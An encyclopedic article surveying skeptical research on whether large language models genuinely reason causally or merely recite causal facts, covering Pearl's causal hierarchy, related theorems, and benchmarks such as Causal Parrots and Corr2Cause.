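# Skeptical studies holding that large language models only mimic causal reasoning

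## What causal reasoning is and why robustness is said to depend on it

Causal reasoning means using information about a situation to work out what causes what, including what an action would bring about and whether things would have turned out differently had something else happened first. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and they answer many causal questions correctly. Researchers disagree about why. On the skeptical view, the models repeat causal statements that people wrote, without reasoning causally themselves. Three studies from 2023 are the usual evidence for this view. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) claim that language models recite causal facts. Corr2Cause tests whether models can infer causation from correlation, and CLadder tests whether they can calculate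 causal effects and counterfactuals.

Whether language models reason causally matters beyond test scores because causal knowledge is often said to make a system robust, meaning that it keeps performing well when conditions differ from those of training. According to this argument, a system that has learned only correlations will fail when those correlations no longer hold, while a system that has learned the causes can infer what has changed.

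### Three levels of causal questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what we see together, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. Intervention concerns what happens if we act, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

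An invented hospital can serve for all three. Half of its patients are severe cases. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it; among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without. For 1,000 patients the records look like this:

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
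| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

At the level of association, treated patients do worse than untreated ones, with recovery rates of 58% and 72%. These rates accurately describe the records and help someone who knows only that a patient got the drug to guess the outcome, but they are a bad guide to policy. If the hospital treated everyone, 250 of the 500 severe cases and 450 of the 500 mild ones would recover, or 70% overall. If it treated no one, 60% would recover, so the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

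The two calculations use the same recovery rates and differ only in how they weight them. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an action as opposed to an observation:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The first line weights by the mix of patients who got the drug, four fifths of whom were severe cases, while the second weights by the mix in the whole hospital. Severity is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables. A confounder can make the two variables correlate even when neither causes the other. Here, severity makes a helpful drug look harmful, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

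A structural causal model (SCM) writes all this down as a set of equations saying how each variable arises from its direct causes and from chance. Let every patient draw three independent random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each variable:

- The case is severe if the first number is below 0.5.
- The patient gets the drug if the second number is below 0.8 (for a severe case) or 0.2 (for a mild one).
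- The patient recovers if the third number is below 0.5 (severe, treated), 0.4 (severe, untreated), 0.9 (mild, treated) or 0.8 (mild, untreated).

The arrows from cause to effect form the causal graph: severity → treatment, severity → recovery, treatment → recovery. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Treating everyone replaces the equation for treatment, which removes the arrow from severity to treatment and therefore the confounding.

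Recovery is a collider, a common effect of two variables, here treatment and severity. Holding a collider fixed can create a misleading correlation, whereas holding a confounder fixed removes one. If the hospital assigns the drug by coin toss, treatment is unrelated to severity across all patients. But among those who don't recover, 83% of the treated patients are severe cases, compared with 75% of the untreated, because a patient who doesn't recover despite getting the drug was probably severely ill to begin with.

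A counterfactual question is whether a patient with a severe case, who got no drug and did not recover, would have recovered with the drug. We can answer this with the SCM in three steps. First, because the patient did not recover without the drug, their third number must have been at least 0.4. Second, we change the treatment and keep the number the same. Third, we work out the new outcome. Recovery with the drug requires a number below 0.5, so this patient would have recovered only if their number was between 0.4 and 0.5. The probability of that is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%.

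That figure depends on equations that the hospital could never check. Suppose treated severe cases recover when their number is 0.5 or *above*. Half of them still recover, so the hospital's records and the result of any clinical trial would be the same. But the answer for this patient becomes 0.5/0.6, about 83%. Under this second model, the drug saves many severe patients and harms almost as many others. As Pearl points out in his note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, nobody can re-run an experiment on people who have already had a drug to see how they would have done without it.

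### What data alone cannot settle

There is the same kind of gap between observation and intervention. A second hospital could have an identical table even if its staff chose treatment at random, recorded severity a week after that decision, and used a drug that made many patients worse. The arrow would then point from treatment to severity, there would be no confounder, and the difference between 58% and 72% would be the drug's real effect. Treating everyone at this hospital would be a mistake, but the table alone can't show which hospital it came from.

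*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is the normal situation. In the paper, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every SCM that matches the true one on all lower-level facts also matches it on all higher-level facts. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the SCMs in which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, which means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. The counterfactual level does collapse to the interventional level in some exceptional SCMs, for instance when one variable simply copies another. The interventional level never collapses to the observational level, because for every SCM there is another that produces the same observational data but gives a different effect for some action.

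The theorem's assumptions are weak. It requires finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops, but it allows hidden common causes. The result depends mainly on treating *every* SCM over the same observed variables as a possible rival, which is what it means to make no causal assumptions. It doesn't depend on any property of the learner, so more data or computing power will not help, whether the learner is a statistician or a neural network.

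Causal inference is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, and ruling out some rival causal models in advance is often enough. Ibeling and Icard (2021) give examples in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. If there are no hidden common causes, and if every independence in the data reflects the causal graph rather than effects that happen to cancel out (an assumption called faithfulness), then experiments always reveal the causal structure. If there are no hidden common causes and the equations are linear with random noise that does not follow a bell curve, observational data are enough. But these assumptions need justification, and Ibeling and Icard prove that statistics cannot verify any assumption strong enough to lead from experimental results to counterfactuals in general.

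### Knowing a causal fact and deriving one

In practice, the assumptions often come from someone who already knows them. A nurse can tell the analyst that doctors judge severity before they prescribe, so the arrow runs from severity to treatment. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem limits what follows from data on severity, treatment and recovery, but it doesn't limit what a person or a machine can learn by being told.

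Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with altitude and temperature. Someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting measurements from cities and mountain ranges and fitting a causal model to them, under assumptions such as the linear ones above, or by reading the Wikipedia article. Both the measurements and the article depend on how the world is, and both lead to the same causal arrow. Either method answers the question "does altitude affect temperature?" equally well, but Zečević and colleagues would reserve the word "understanding" for learning from the measurements.

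That seems too strict, since most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from others. A person who can also derive causal facts can answer questions that the stored ones don't cover. Somebody who has read that the hospital's drug works can recommend it, but they need a derivation to say that treating everyone would raise recovery by ten points and not twenty, or to see that the advice reverses if the staff record severity a week later. Corr2Cause tests whether models can derive a graph from a pattern of correlations, and CLadder tests whether they can derive the size of an effect from a graph with numbers attached. *Causal Parrots* claims that language models have only the stored facts. A correct answer could come from either recall or derivation, so a test can distinguish them only if recall could not answer its questions.

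### From causal models to robustness

A distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it. Suppose the hospital trains a program on its records to predict recovery only from whether the patient got the drug. The program learns a recovery rate of 58% for patients who got the drug and 72% for those who didn't. Then the hospital starts giving the drug by coin toss. The true rates become 70% and 60%, so the program now ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Somebody with the causal model could have worked out the new rates before the first new patient arrived, because the shift changed one equation and left the others as they were. Statisticians such as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, connect reliable causal conclusions with robustness to distribution shift in this sense.

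So a causal model is enough for adapting to such a change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that it is also necessary for adapting to a large enough set of shifts. This is much less obvious, because many machine-learning systems cope with new conditions although nobody gave them a causal model, and perhaps they could rely on other regularities instead.

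In their setting an agent observes some features of its environment and makes one decision, and a payoff follows from the decision and the state of the environment. The shifts are interventions on the environment's variables that do not depend on the other variables: fixing a value, moving it by a constant amount, hiding an input from the agent, or a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has happened but gets no chance to retrain, like a doctor transferred to a ward where all the patients have already had some treatment. Its regret is the expected payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy. Apart from this, the theorem needs the following assumptions:

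- The decision does not alter the parts of the environment that the payoff depends on. This holds for classification and prediction, and fails for most robotics and game playing.
- No single policy is best under every distribution, since otherwise there would be nothing to adapt to.
- The list of environment variables includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.

For almost all tasks of this kind, if an agent has zero regret under all the shifts, its policies determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. If its regret is small but above zero, its policies determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret.

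Consider a small example similar to Richens and Everitt's simplified proof. An agent at a hospital decides whether to reserve a follow-up bed. A reserved bed earns one point if the patient fails to recover and loses one point if the patient recovers; not reserving earns nothing. An observer knows these payoffs but doesn't know what the drug does. The observer tells the agent that with probability q everyone gets the drug, and that otherwise nobody recovers. When q is 0, the agent reserves. When q is 1, reserving would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the agent does not. The best point to switch between these choices is where −0.4q + (1 − q) = 0, at q ≈ 0.71. The observer sees only where the agent switches, and calculates from this that 70% of patients recover when everyone gets the drug. A second round with "nobody gets the drug" puts the switch at about 0.83 and recovery at 60%. The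 two recovery rates differ, so the drug affects recovery. The full proof applies this method to one variable after another, working back from the payoff along the arrows.

An agent with some regret will switch decisions a little too early or too late, which makes causal structure harder to infer from its choices, though perhaps less than one would expect. Richens and Everitt simulated agents in 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. Even when they allowed a regret of 30% of the payoff difference between the two decisions, the causal direction inferred from the agents' choices was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

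Skeptics can build a serious argument from the two theorems. Robustness to all these shifts requires a causal model, and observational data without causal assumptions do not determine one. A system that has learned from such data alone therefore cannot be robust to all these shifts. Richens and Everitt draw this conclusion for ordinary prediction tasks. It extends to language models only if their training text is observational data in the relevant sense, which is doubtful because much of that text reports experiments and states causes outright.

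The theorem requires competence under interventions on *every* variable in the environment, so an agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model. It also does not cover agents whose actions change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses such agents by considering those that pursue sequences of goals in an environment they can fully observe. It shows that an agent's choices between either-or goals can be used to estimate the probability of each next state after each action, and that the estimate improves as the agent handles longer sequences. Agents that look only one step ahead need no model of these probabilities. The recovered model describes the consequences of actions, which is less than a causal graph of the variables inside each state.

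In the 2024 theorem, "has learned a causal model" means that the agent's policy contains the same information as one. An outsider could reconstruct the graph from the agent's choices, as the observer did with the hospital beds, but the agent need not have anything like a graph inside it or be able to put one into words. The theorem is also about decisions, whereas the evidence in the dispute over language models consists largely of answers to exam questions. An agent could decide well under every shift and still fail a written test on confounders and colliders, or pass the test and decide badly once conditions change.

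## Causal Parrots: the claim that language models recite causal facts

Language models often answer causal questions correctly, even though the Causal Hierarchy Theorem seems to imply that a system that learns only by predicting text cannot. Zečević and colleagues explain this by arguing that the data can contain the causal assumptions, which they regard as a loophole in the theorem. For instance, an encyclopedia states that altitude affects temperature.

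On this account, the model learns only correlations between pieces of text. A statement that altitude affects temperature is correlated with a "yes" to the question of whether it does, because both depend on the same fact about the world, which is their confounder. Neither causes the other, since editing the statement would not change the answer elsewhere. Texts also contain false causal claims, and a model that learns this way will repeat them.

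### The meta SCM

Zečević and colleagues formalize the idea by defining a meta SCM. One SCM is "meta" with respect to another if observational data from the first can answer questions about interventions in the second. For example, the process that produces encyclopedias is meta with respect to the weather, because encyclopedias describe what a change in altitude would do.

Their worked example starts from a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption per head and its number of Nobel laureates per 10 million people. Suppose that wealth causes both and that chocolate has no effect on prizes. In a simplified version, each country tosses three fair coins, one each for wealth, chocolate and prizes. It eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and it has many laureates if the wealth and prize coins both do. Then:

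P(many laureates | high chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(high chocolate)) = P(many laureates) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

A country that eats a lot of chocolate must be rich, so its chance of having many laureates depends only on the prize coin. Forcing a country to eat chocolate changes neither its wealth nor its prize coin, so its chance of having many laureates stays at the overall rate of 1/4.

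Someone who has only the table of countries can calculate both numbers but cannot tell which one answers the question about forcing. The meta SCM has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of the first SCM, written as a grid with a one for each arrow and zeros elsewhere. Anyone who observes this variable can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and so knows that the answer is 1/4.

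The example does not quite fit the definition, because deriving the number 1/4 takes both the graph and the overall rate of laureates, which comes from the ordinary data. This is easy to fix, since a text can report rates as well as arrows. The example also contains a small derivation, which is harder to reconcile with a theory of recitation. Someone has to infer from the missing arrow that the answer is 1/4 and not 1/2.

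### The conjecture and how to prove it

Zečević and colleagues then propose the "correlation of causal facts" conjecture. It holds that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because its training text contained the fact, and because replying with that fact minimized the training error. They list what a proof would require:

- identifying the meta SCM that generated the causal facts in the training text;
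- showing that those facts are the best answers as measured by training error;
- showing that models really do give those facts as answers.

They consider the first two tasks infeasible or nearly so, so their experiments test only whether models give the facts as answers. This is a weak test of the conjecture because a model that worked out the right answers would also pass.

### What the experiments found

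The experiments used GPT-3 from OpenAI, Luminous from the German company Aleph Alpha, and OPT from Meta. Zečević and colleagues later added GPT-4. One set of 36 questions covered intuitive physics, such as what we can conclude about a table if a ball rolls off it. The researchers graded the answers themselves and accepted any plausible outcome. Another set of 20 questions covered causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. The chains had up to ten variables, and some questions shuffled the order of the statements or asked only about the middle of a chain. In a further run, the prompt included up to eight examples solved step by step.

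| | Physics (36) | Chains (20) | Chains with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 61% | 45% | 100% |
| Luminous | 11% | 50% | 75% |
| OPT | 19% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 100% | – |

Answering "yes" to every chain question would have scored 75%, and without examples the three older models did worse than that. The gains of Luminous and OPT mean little, because with some sets of examples they gave the same answer to every question. GPT-3's rise to 100% is harder to dismiss. Zečević and colleagues object that the examples give the model a thought process to copy, so a correct answer no longer shows understanding. But a model that copies a procedure and applies it correctly to new variables is doing more than reciting a causal fact.

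The researchers suspect that GPT-4 scored highly because the test questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. An earlier version of the paper was online before OpenAI trained GPT-4, and the researchers had also sent their questions to OpenAI through its API. They call this explanation speculative and cannot check it.

A smaller test of 15 questions about short chains is more informative because six of the questions use invented words, such as "Quab" and "Blaong", whose effects no encyclopedia describes. GPT-4 answered all six correctly without any solved examples, while GPT-3 answered none correctly. Zečević and colleagues do not list these questions among the possibly contaminated ones. However, six yes-or-no questions are a small sample.

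For tasks that require only recall, the researchers used six small causal graphs that other work treats as known, on subjects such as health, driving and cancer. They asked each model about every pair of variables, in both directions and in five wordings, and compared the resulting arrows with the accepted graph. One measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted arrows that are right) and recall (the share of true arrows that the model predicts). GPT-3 scored between 0.11 and 0.47. GPT-4 scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on the five graphs where the researchers could grade it, but on four of those five it had at least as many wrong and missing arrows in total as GPT-3. On the sixth graph, GPT-4 often replied, reasonably, that it did not know who "John" and "Mary" were.

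The simplest of the six graphs has a single arrow, linking altitude and temperature. The paper also uses this link as its example of a fact that a model could pick up from Wikipedia. GPT-3 found the arrow in only one of the five wordings. Zečević and colleagues conclude that the models are at best weak parrots, which often fail to repeat facts from their training text.

Their last experiment replaced the model's answers with an explicit lookup. They took 16,567 cause-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts, and wrote each one in five wordings, in both the correct and the reversed direction. They converted these sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. To decide whether driving style affects fuel use, they found the nearest stored sentence and checked whether it was true or reversed. The nearest was usually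 "driving causes lack of fuel", which gave the correct arrow in four of five wordings. The lookup did better than asking GPT-3 directly on four of the six graphs and worse on the other two. On the driving graph, F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.61. Looking up stated facts can therefore match GPT-3's performance, but GPT-3 might still arrive at its answers in some other way.

### Does the conclusion follow?

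As the paper uses it, the conjecture is hard to refute, because correct answers count as recitation and wrong answers as weak recitation. The paper attributes GPT-4's good results to contamination, and GPT-3's good results with solved examples to copying. A correct answer that no text contains could count against the conjecture, and correct answers to questions with invented words come close to that. A defender could reply that the training text contains the rule "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" many times. That is surely true, but a model that applies a stored general rule to new cases is deriving answers, which the conjecture was supposed to rule out.

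The paper also uses "causal" in two senses. Early on, it says that a model is causal with respect to a query if it answers with the right interventional fact, whatever the source of that fact. By this standard, a parrot that gives the right answer is causal for that question. Yet the abstract says that language models "cannot be causal". One could reconcile the two by reading the second claim as about causal questions in general, but then the paper needs an argument that models cannot go beyond the facts they have read.

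The paper's conclusion gives three reasons. The first is that language models train on text rather than physical measurements, but text contains many reported measurements, including experimental results. The second is that language models contain no explicit causal assumptions, such as written-out structural equations. They could still hold the same information implicitly, which is all that Richens and Everitt's theorem attributes to a robust agent. The third is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which the paper says prohibits any model from making causal inferences from purely observational data. This conflicts with the paper's main idea. If text can supply causal assumptions, the theorem's condition that there are none does not hold, so the theorem cannot show that a model trained on text is incapable of causal inference.

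### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

An earlier version of *Causal Parrots* warned that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote this sentence in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* and set out to test it. They ask whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments, and then discover something new.

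The researchers trained an agent purely by imitation. It saw recordings of an expert working with five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the recordings, D never affected E. They then put the agent in systems where D was the main influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, found the link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the optimal ones more closely than did those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

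In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent correctly experimented only on those five, even though it had never seen them together. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. When its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations, it applied the strategy to new cases.

This result is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The agent only watched the recordings, but they showed an expert's interventions, so they were not observational data in Pearl's sense. The agent also had to intervene for itself at test time. Still, the result refutes the claim that passive training rules out causal generalization. How far it extends to ordinary language models depends on how closely their training text, such as scientific papers and repair manuals, resembles the expert's tidy recordings.

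### Evidence that models recall causal facts

The best-known opposing results came from Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, who reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 and GPT-4 outperformed the best statistical methods on several public datasets. One was the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to identify which variable is the cause. The language models were given only the variables' names, not the measurements that statistical methods use.

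Zečević and colleagues replied that the collection's makers do not guarantee its answers and that some are educated guesses. Their example pairs the week of measurement with the protein content of cows' milk, which seems a poor choice, since protein content cannot change the date. Their stronger reply is that recitation would produce the same good results on familiar pairs. Kıcıman's team had itself acknowledged recitation as a reasonable explanation. The team also found that GPT-4 could fill in 61% of the withheld part of the dataset's table, as Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) report in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*. GPT-4 may still have worked out some of the directions, but results on a partly memorized dataset can't show this.

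Feng and colleagues looked for causal facts in the public training data of two models, OLMo and BLOOM. In OLMo's data, the phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and the reverse 99 times. Across several sets of causal relations, the models did better on those that appeared more often in the data. To test whether frequency was the reason, the researchers made up 100 causal relations between nonexistent things and inserted them into documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. After further training on these documents, OLMo's accuracy rose with each increase in frequency. Adding reversed or negated versions of the relations made OLMo less confident in the correct ones.

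This is the most direct evidence for the parrot account, because the study varies how often the text states a fact and measures the effect on the answers. The evidence covers relatively small models and questions of the form "does X cause Y?", which a stored fact can answer. The same study shows that models adapt what they have stored to the circumstances in the prompt. For example, rain causes flooding, but light rain in a city with good drains may not. On one set of relations, GPT-4o affirmed 69% when asked directly, 92% when the prompt described circumstances that favored the causal link, and 27% when the circumstances were against it.

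Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors, later co-wrote *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025), which examines how much models remember of the standard tests. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the name of a causal graph and asked for its variables. It listed those of the well-known "Cancer" graph perfectly and most of those of "Asia", another standard medical example, but none for four graphs published after its training data ended. A method that builds a causal graph by questioning a language model scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Memory probably explains part of this gap, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder because the five experts who built it disagreed substantially about which arrows to include.

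*DMCD* (2026), which has a language model propose causal graphs from descriptions of the variables, found no evidence that the model had memorized the benchmark graphs. The model seemed to rely on what the descriptions meant. It may still have been drawing on causal facts from other texts, which it could do without having memorized the benchmark.

### Questions whose answers are not in the text

Another way to test for recitation is to ask about events more recent than the training data. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built such questions from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the four models they tested, correctly answered 99% of a set of questions from 2011 or before, 76% of the easier of two new sets and 69% of the harder one. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models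 mainly retrieve causal knowledge and lack genuine causal reasoning.

But the new questions differ from the old ones in more than age. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and the harder set includes invented cause-effect pairs as decoys. Both new sets draw on the same articles, so the seven-point gap between them must come from how the questions were built. That could also explain some of the drop from 99% to 76%. Claude scored 93% on a set of questions that ChatGPT had recently generated, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a likely resemblance to training text. All four models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

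Psychologists use a cleaner method, stating the causal structure in the question and asking for a judgment that depends on it. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a collider, a structure in which two independent causes share an effect. If the effect is present, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely, because there is less left for it to explain. This is called explaining away, and people do it only weakly. In earlier experiments with 48 students, people also tended to think that the presence of one cause made the other more likely, even when they knew nothing about the effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated the other cause as more likely instead of less. The models' answers also varied more than the students' with the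 subject matter (weather, economics or sociology), which suggests that the models were mixing in information about those subjects from their training data.

The follow-up, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), removed that possibility. It tested more than 20 models, replacing the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" in some prompts and adding irrelevant sentences to others. Most models still explained away more strongly than people did and treated the two causes as independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in every condition. Many other models' answers varied more, though asking the models to reason step by step usually made their answers more stable.

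With random strings for names, the models have no stored causal fact to repeat, so these judgments must come from applying something general to the structure in the prompt. They may well have learned it from textbooks. However, the test covers only colliders, and its questions give no probabilities, so they have no exact right answers. Stronger explaining away is also not always better. Dettki and colleagues found that models tend to treat the stated causes as the only ones, whereas people allow for unmentioned causes, which is often wise outside the laboratory.

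### A claimed proof of impossibility

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) claim to prove what *Causal Parrots* only conjectured. They argue that language models trained with the usual methods cannot learn to tell similar causal graphs apart, regardless of data or scale.

Their theorem treats the model as a scorer that turns each question and candidate answer into a list of features and then takes a weighted sum. If two candidates have almost the same features, and the weights cannot be too large, the scores must be almost equal:

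difference in scores ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ is small when the two candidates' features are nearly proportional. Roy and Parbhoo argue that as graphs grow, the decisive words make up a smaller share of the text, so δ shrinks towards zero and the scores become indistinguishable.

The inequality does not hold in general. Two lists of features can be exactly proportional, so that δ is zero, and still give different scores because the numbers in one list are larger. The bound is valid if the two lists have the same magnitude, but even then it applies to language models only if their features stay nearly fixed during training, a condition known as lazy training. Roy and Parbhoo assume this without showing it. Networks that learn new features can represent two similar texts very differently, and the paper acknowledges that training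 outside the lazy regime might avoid the bound.

The central example is also wrong. It uses a chain, V1 → V2 → V3, and a fork, V1 ← V2 → V3, which are Markov equivalent because they imply the same pattern of dependence and independence. In both, V1 and V3 are correlated but become independent once V2 is held fixed. Roy and Parbhoo say that the two graphs are not Markov equivalent, and that they produce identical descriptions but require opposite answers. By the paper's own rule, a causal claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the description, so an identical description cannot require two different answers to the same question.

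The experiments don't support the argument. The paper's own results table lists an F1 score of 92 out of 100 for a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Corr2Cause, where the graphs have at most six variables. Roy and Parbhoo built a new test with graphs of up to 24 variables, and a fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 35% on the largest. But the correct answer to every question in that test is "no". A program that always answers "no" would score 100%, so the test can't measure whether a model distinguishes one graph from another.

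As a remedy, they propose asking a language model a series of simpler questions, such as whether V3 would change if somebody set V1, and having a separate program update the probability of each graph after every reply. They prove that this finds the true graph if the replies are right more often than not. For a chain and a fork, though, the description does not show whether setting V1 would change V3. A real experiment could settle this, but a language model with only the description has to guess.

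## Corr2Cause: a test of inferring causation from correlation

Corr2Cause, introduced by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, calls its variables A, B, C and so on. Most earlier tests used familiar causes and effects, so a model could answer from memory. Each question in Corr2Cause lists all the correlations and independences among the variables and then states a causal claim, such as "A directly causes C". The model has to say whether the claim follows, and the listed relations are enough to determine the answer.

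### How the questions are made

A program lists all 6,325 causal graphs with two to six variables and no loops, counting graphs that differ only in their labels as one. For each graph, it works out which variables would be independent of each other, either outright or once others are held fixed. It then groups the graphs that imply the same pattern into 2,376 Markov equivalence classes. Observational data on these independences cannot distinguish between graphs in the same class.

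There are six kinds of claim. Four are that one variable causes the other, directly or indirectly, in either direction. The other two are that the variables have a common cause or that they have a common effect. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph in the class.

Suppose that A and B are independent and that both correlate with C. Then A and B each have a direct link to C but not to each other, and there are four ways to draw the arrows:

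- A → C → B
- A ← C ← B
- A ← C → B
- A → C ← B

The first three graphs would make A and B correlated. Only the last leaves them independent, so it is the only graph in its class, and "A directly causes C" is valid.

Now suppose that all three variables correlate, but that A and C become independent once B is held fixed. The only direct links are then A–B and B–C. The collider, A → B ← C, does not fit, because it would make A and C independent even without holding B fixed. The chain in either direction and the fork A ← B → C all fit. A directly causes B in only one of these three graphs, so the claim "A directly causes B" is not valid, meaning that it may be true but does not follow from the correlations.

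These inferences from correlation to causation are consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem because they rest on causal assumptions. Each question describes a "closed system", which rules out hidden common causes. The answers also assume faithfulness, which the questions don't state. Without faithfulness, C in the first example could cause both A and B while A also affects B in a way that exactly cancels the correlation C creates between them. A reader who allowed for such coincidences would have to answer "no" to every question in the test.

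### The PC algorithm

Under these assumptions, a short program can answer every question. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, either outright or with others held fixed.
3. Look for two unlinked variables that share a neighbor. If making them independent did not require holding that neighbor fixed, the neighbor is a collider, so draw both arrows towards it.
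4. Direct any other link for which the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

Any link that is still undirected points one way in some graphs of the class and the other way in others. The last task is to check whether the claim holds in every graph of the class.

In the first example, step 2 removes the link between A and B, and step 3 draws both arrows towards C. In the second, step 2 removes the link between A and C, but step 3 draws no arrows because B had to be held fixed.

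### The results in 2023

The claim is valid in 18.57% of the dataset's 207,972 questions. Jin and colleagues gave 17 models a smaller test set, in which 15.23% of the claims were valid. Accuracy is misleading because a program that always answers "no" would be right 84.77% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 64.60%. The main measure is therefore the F1 score for finding valid claims, which would be zero for that program.

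BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored highest, at 33.38 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 29.08. Jin and colleagues compare these scores with 20.38 for uniform random guessing, but other baselines that involve no reasoning score higher. Always answering "yes", as GPT-3 Curie did, scores 26.43. The published results by type of claim imply that 121 of the 342 valid claims are among the 373 about common effects. Answering "yes" to those 373 and "no" to everything else would score 33.8, slightly more than the best model.

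GPT-4 said "no" to every claim that one variable directly causes another, including all the valid ones, and "yes" to about 86% of the claims about a common cause, most of which were invalid. One would expect these answers from a model that had learned the slogan that correlation is not causation and that some third factor may be responsible. That is good advice in general, but following it here means ignoring the details of the question.

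The prompt told the models to answer only "Yes" or "No", so they could not write out steps, and few people could run the PC algorithm on six variables in their heads. But room for reasoning did not help much at the time. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two examples and asked it to think step by step, its score rose from 21.69 to 25.44, still below the score for always saying "yes".

### Training on the test

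Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models by training them further on about 200,000 questions of the same kind. The best one, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, reached an F1 of 94.74. To find out what it had learned, they ran two perturbation tests, which change the wording or the variable names but not the correct answers. Its F1 fell to 55.45 when they reworded the claims, for instance from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 67.87 when they renamed A, B, C as Z, Y, X. Every other fine-tuned model also did worse on both tests.

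The PC algorithm gives the same answer whatever the variables are called, so the model had not learned anything equivalent to it. The model had probably learned, in part, to recognize phrasing. In the training data, phrases such as "a cause for" occur mostly in invalid claims, and so do some variable names in certain positions. After the renaming, the model found only 18% to 30% of the valid claims about indirect causes, although most of the claims it accepted were valid.

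The models had also learned something more general, since 55.45 and 67.87 are far above any score achieved without training in 2023. These results are weak evidence about language models as a whole. RoBERTa-Large is tiny by current standards, and it learned only from questions paired with yes-or-no labels. The training didn't show it how to work out the answer from the question.

### Models that write out the steps

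In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) supplied a method, the PC algorithm, in the prompt. They split the algorithm into eight questions, gave worked examples for each, and passed each answer on to the next question. This raised the F1 scores of all five models tested. The score of Google's PaLM 2 rose from 30 with ordinary worked examples to 64 with the eight questions.

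They also tested robustness, but unlike Jin and colleagues, they changed the wording and variable names in the worked examples and left the test questions alone. PaLM 2's score did not fall with different names and fell only slightly with different wording. This is a fair comparison with the earlier tests, because in both the model answers questions that look different from the ones it learned from. PaLM 2 did worse on questions with five or six variables than on those with fewer. Its near-perfect accuracy on the latter means little, because almost all of those claims are invalid.

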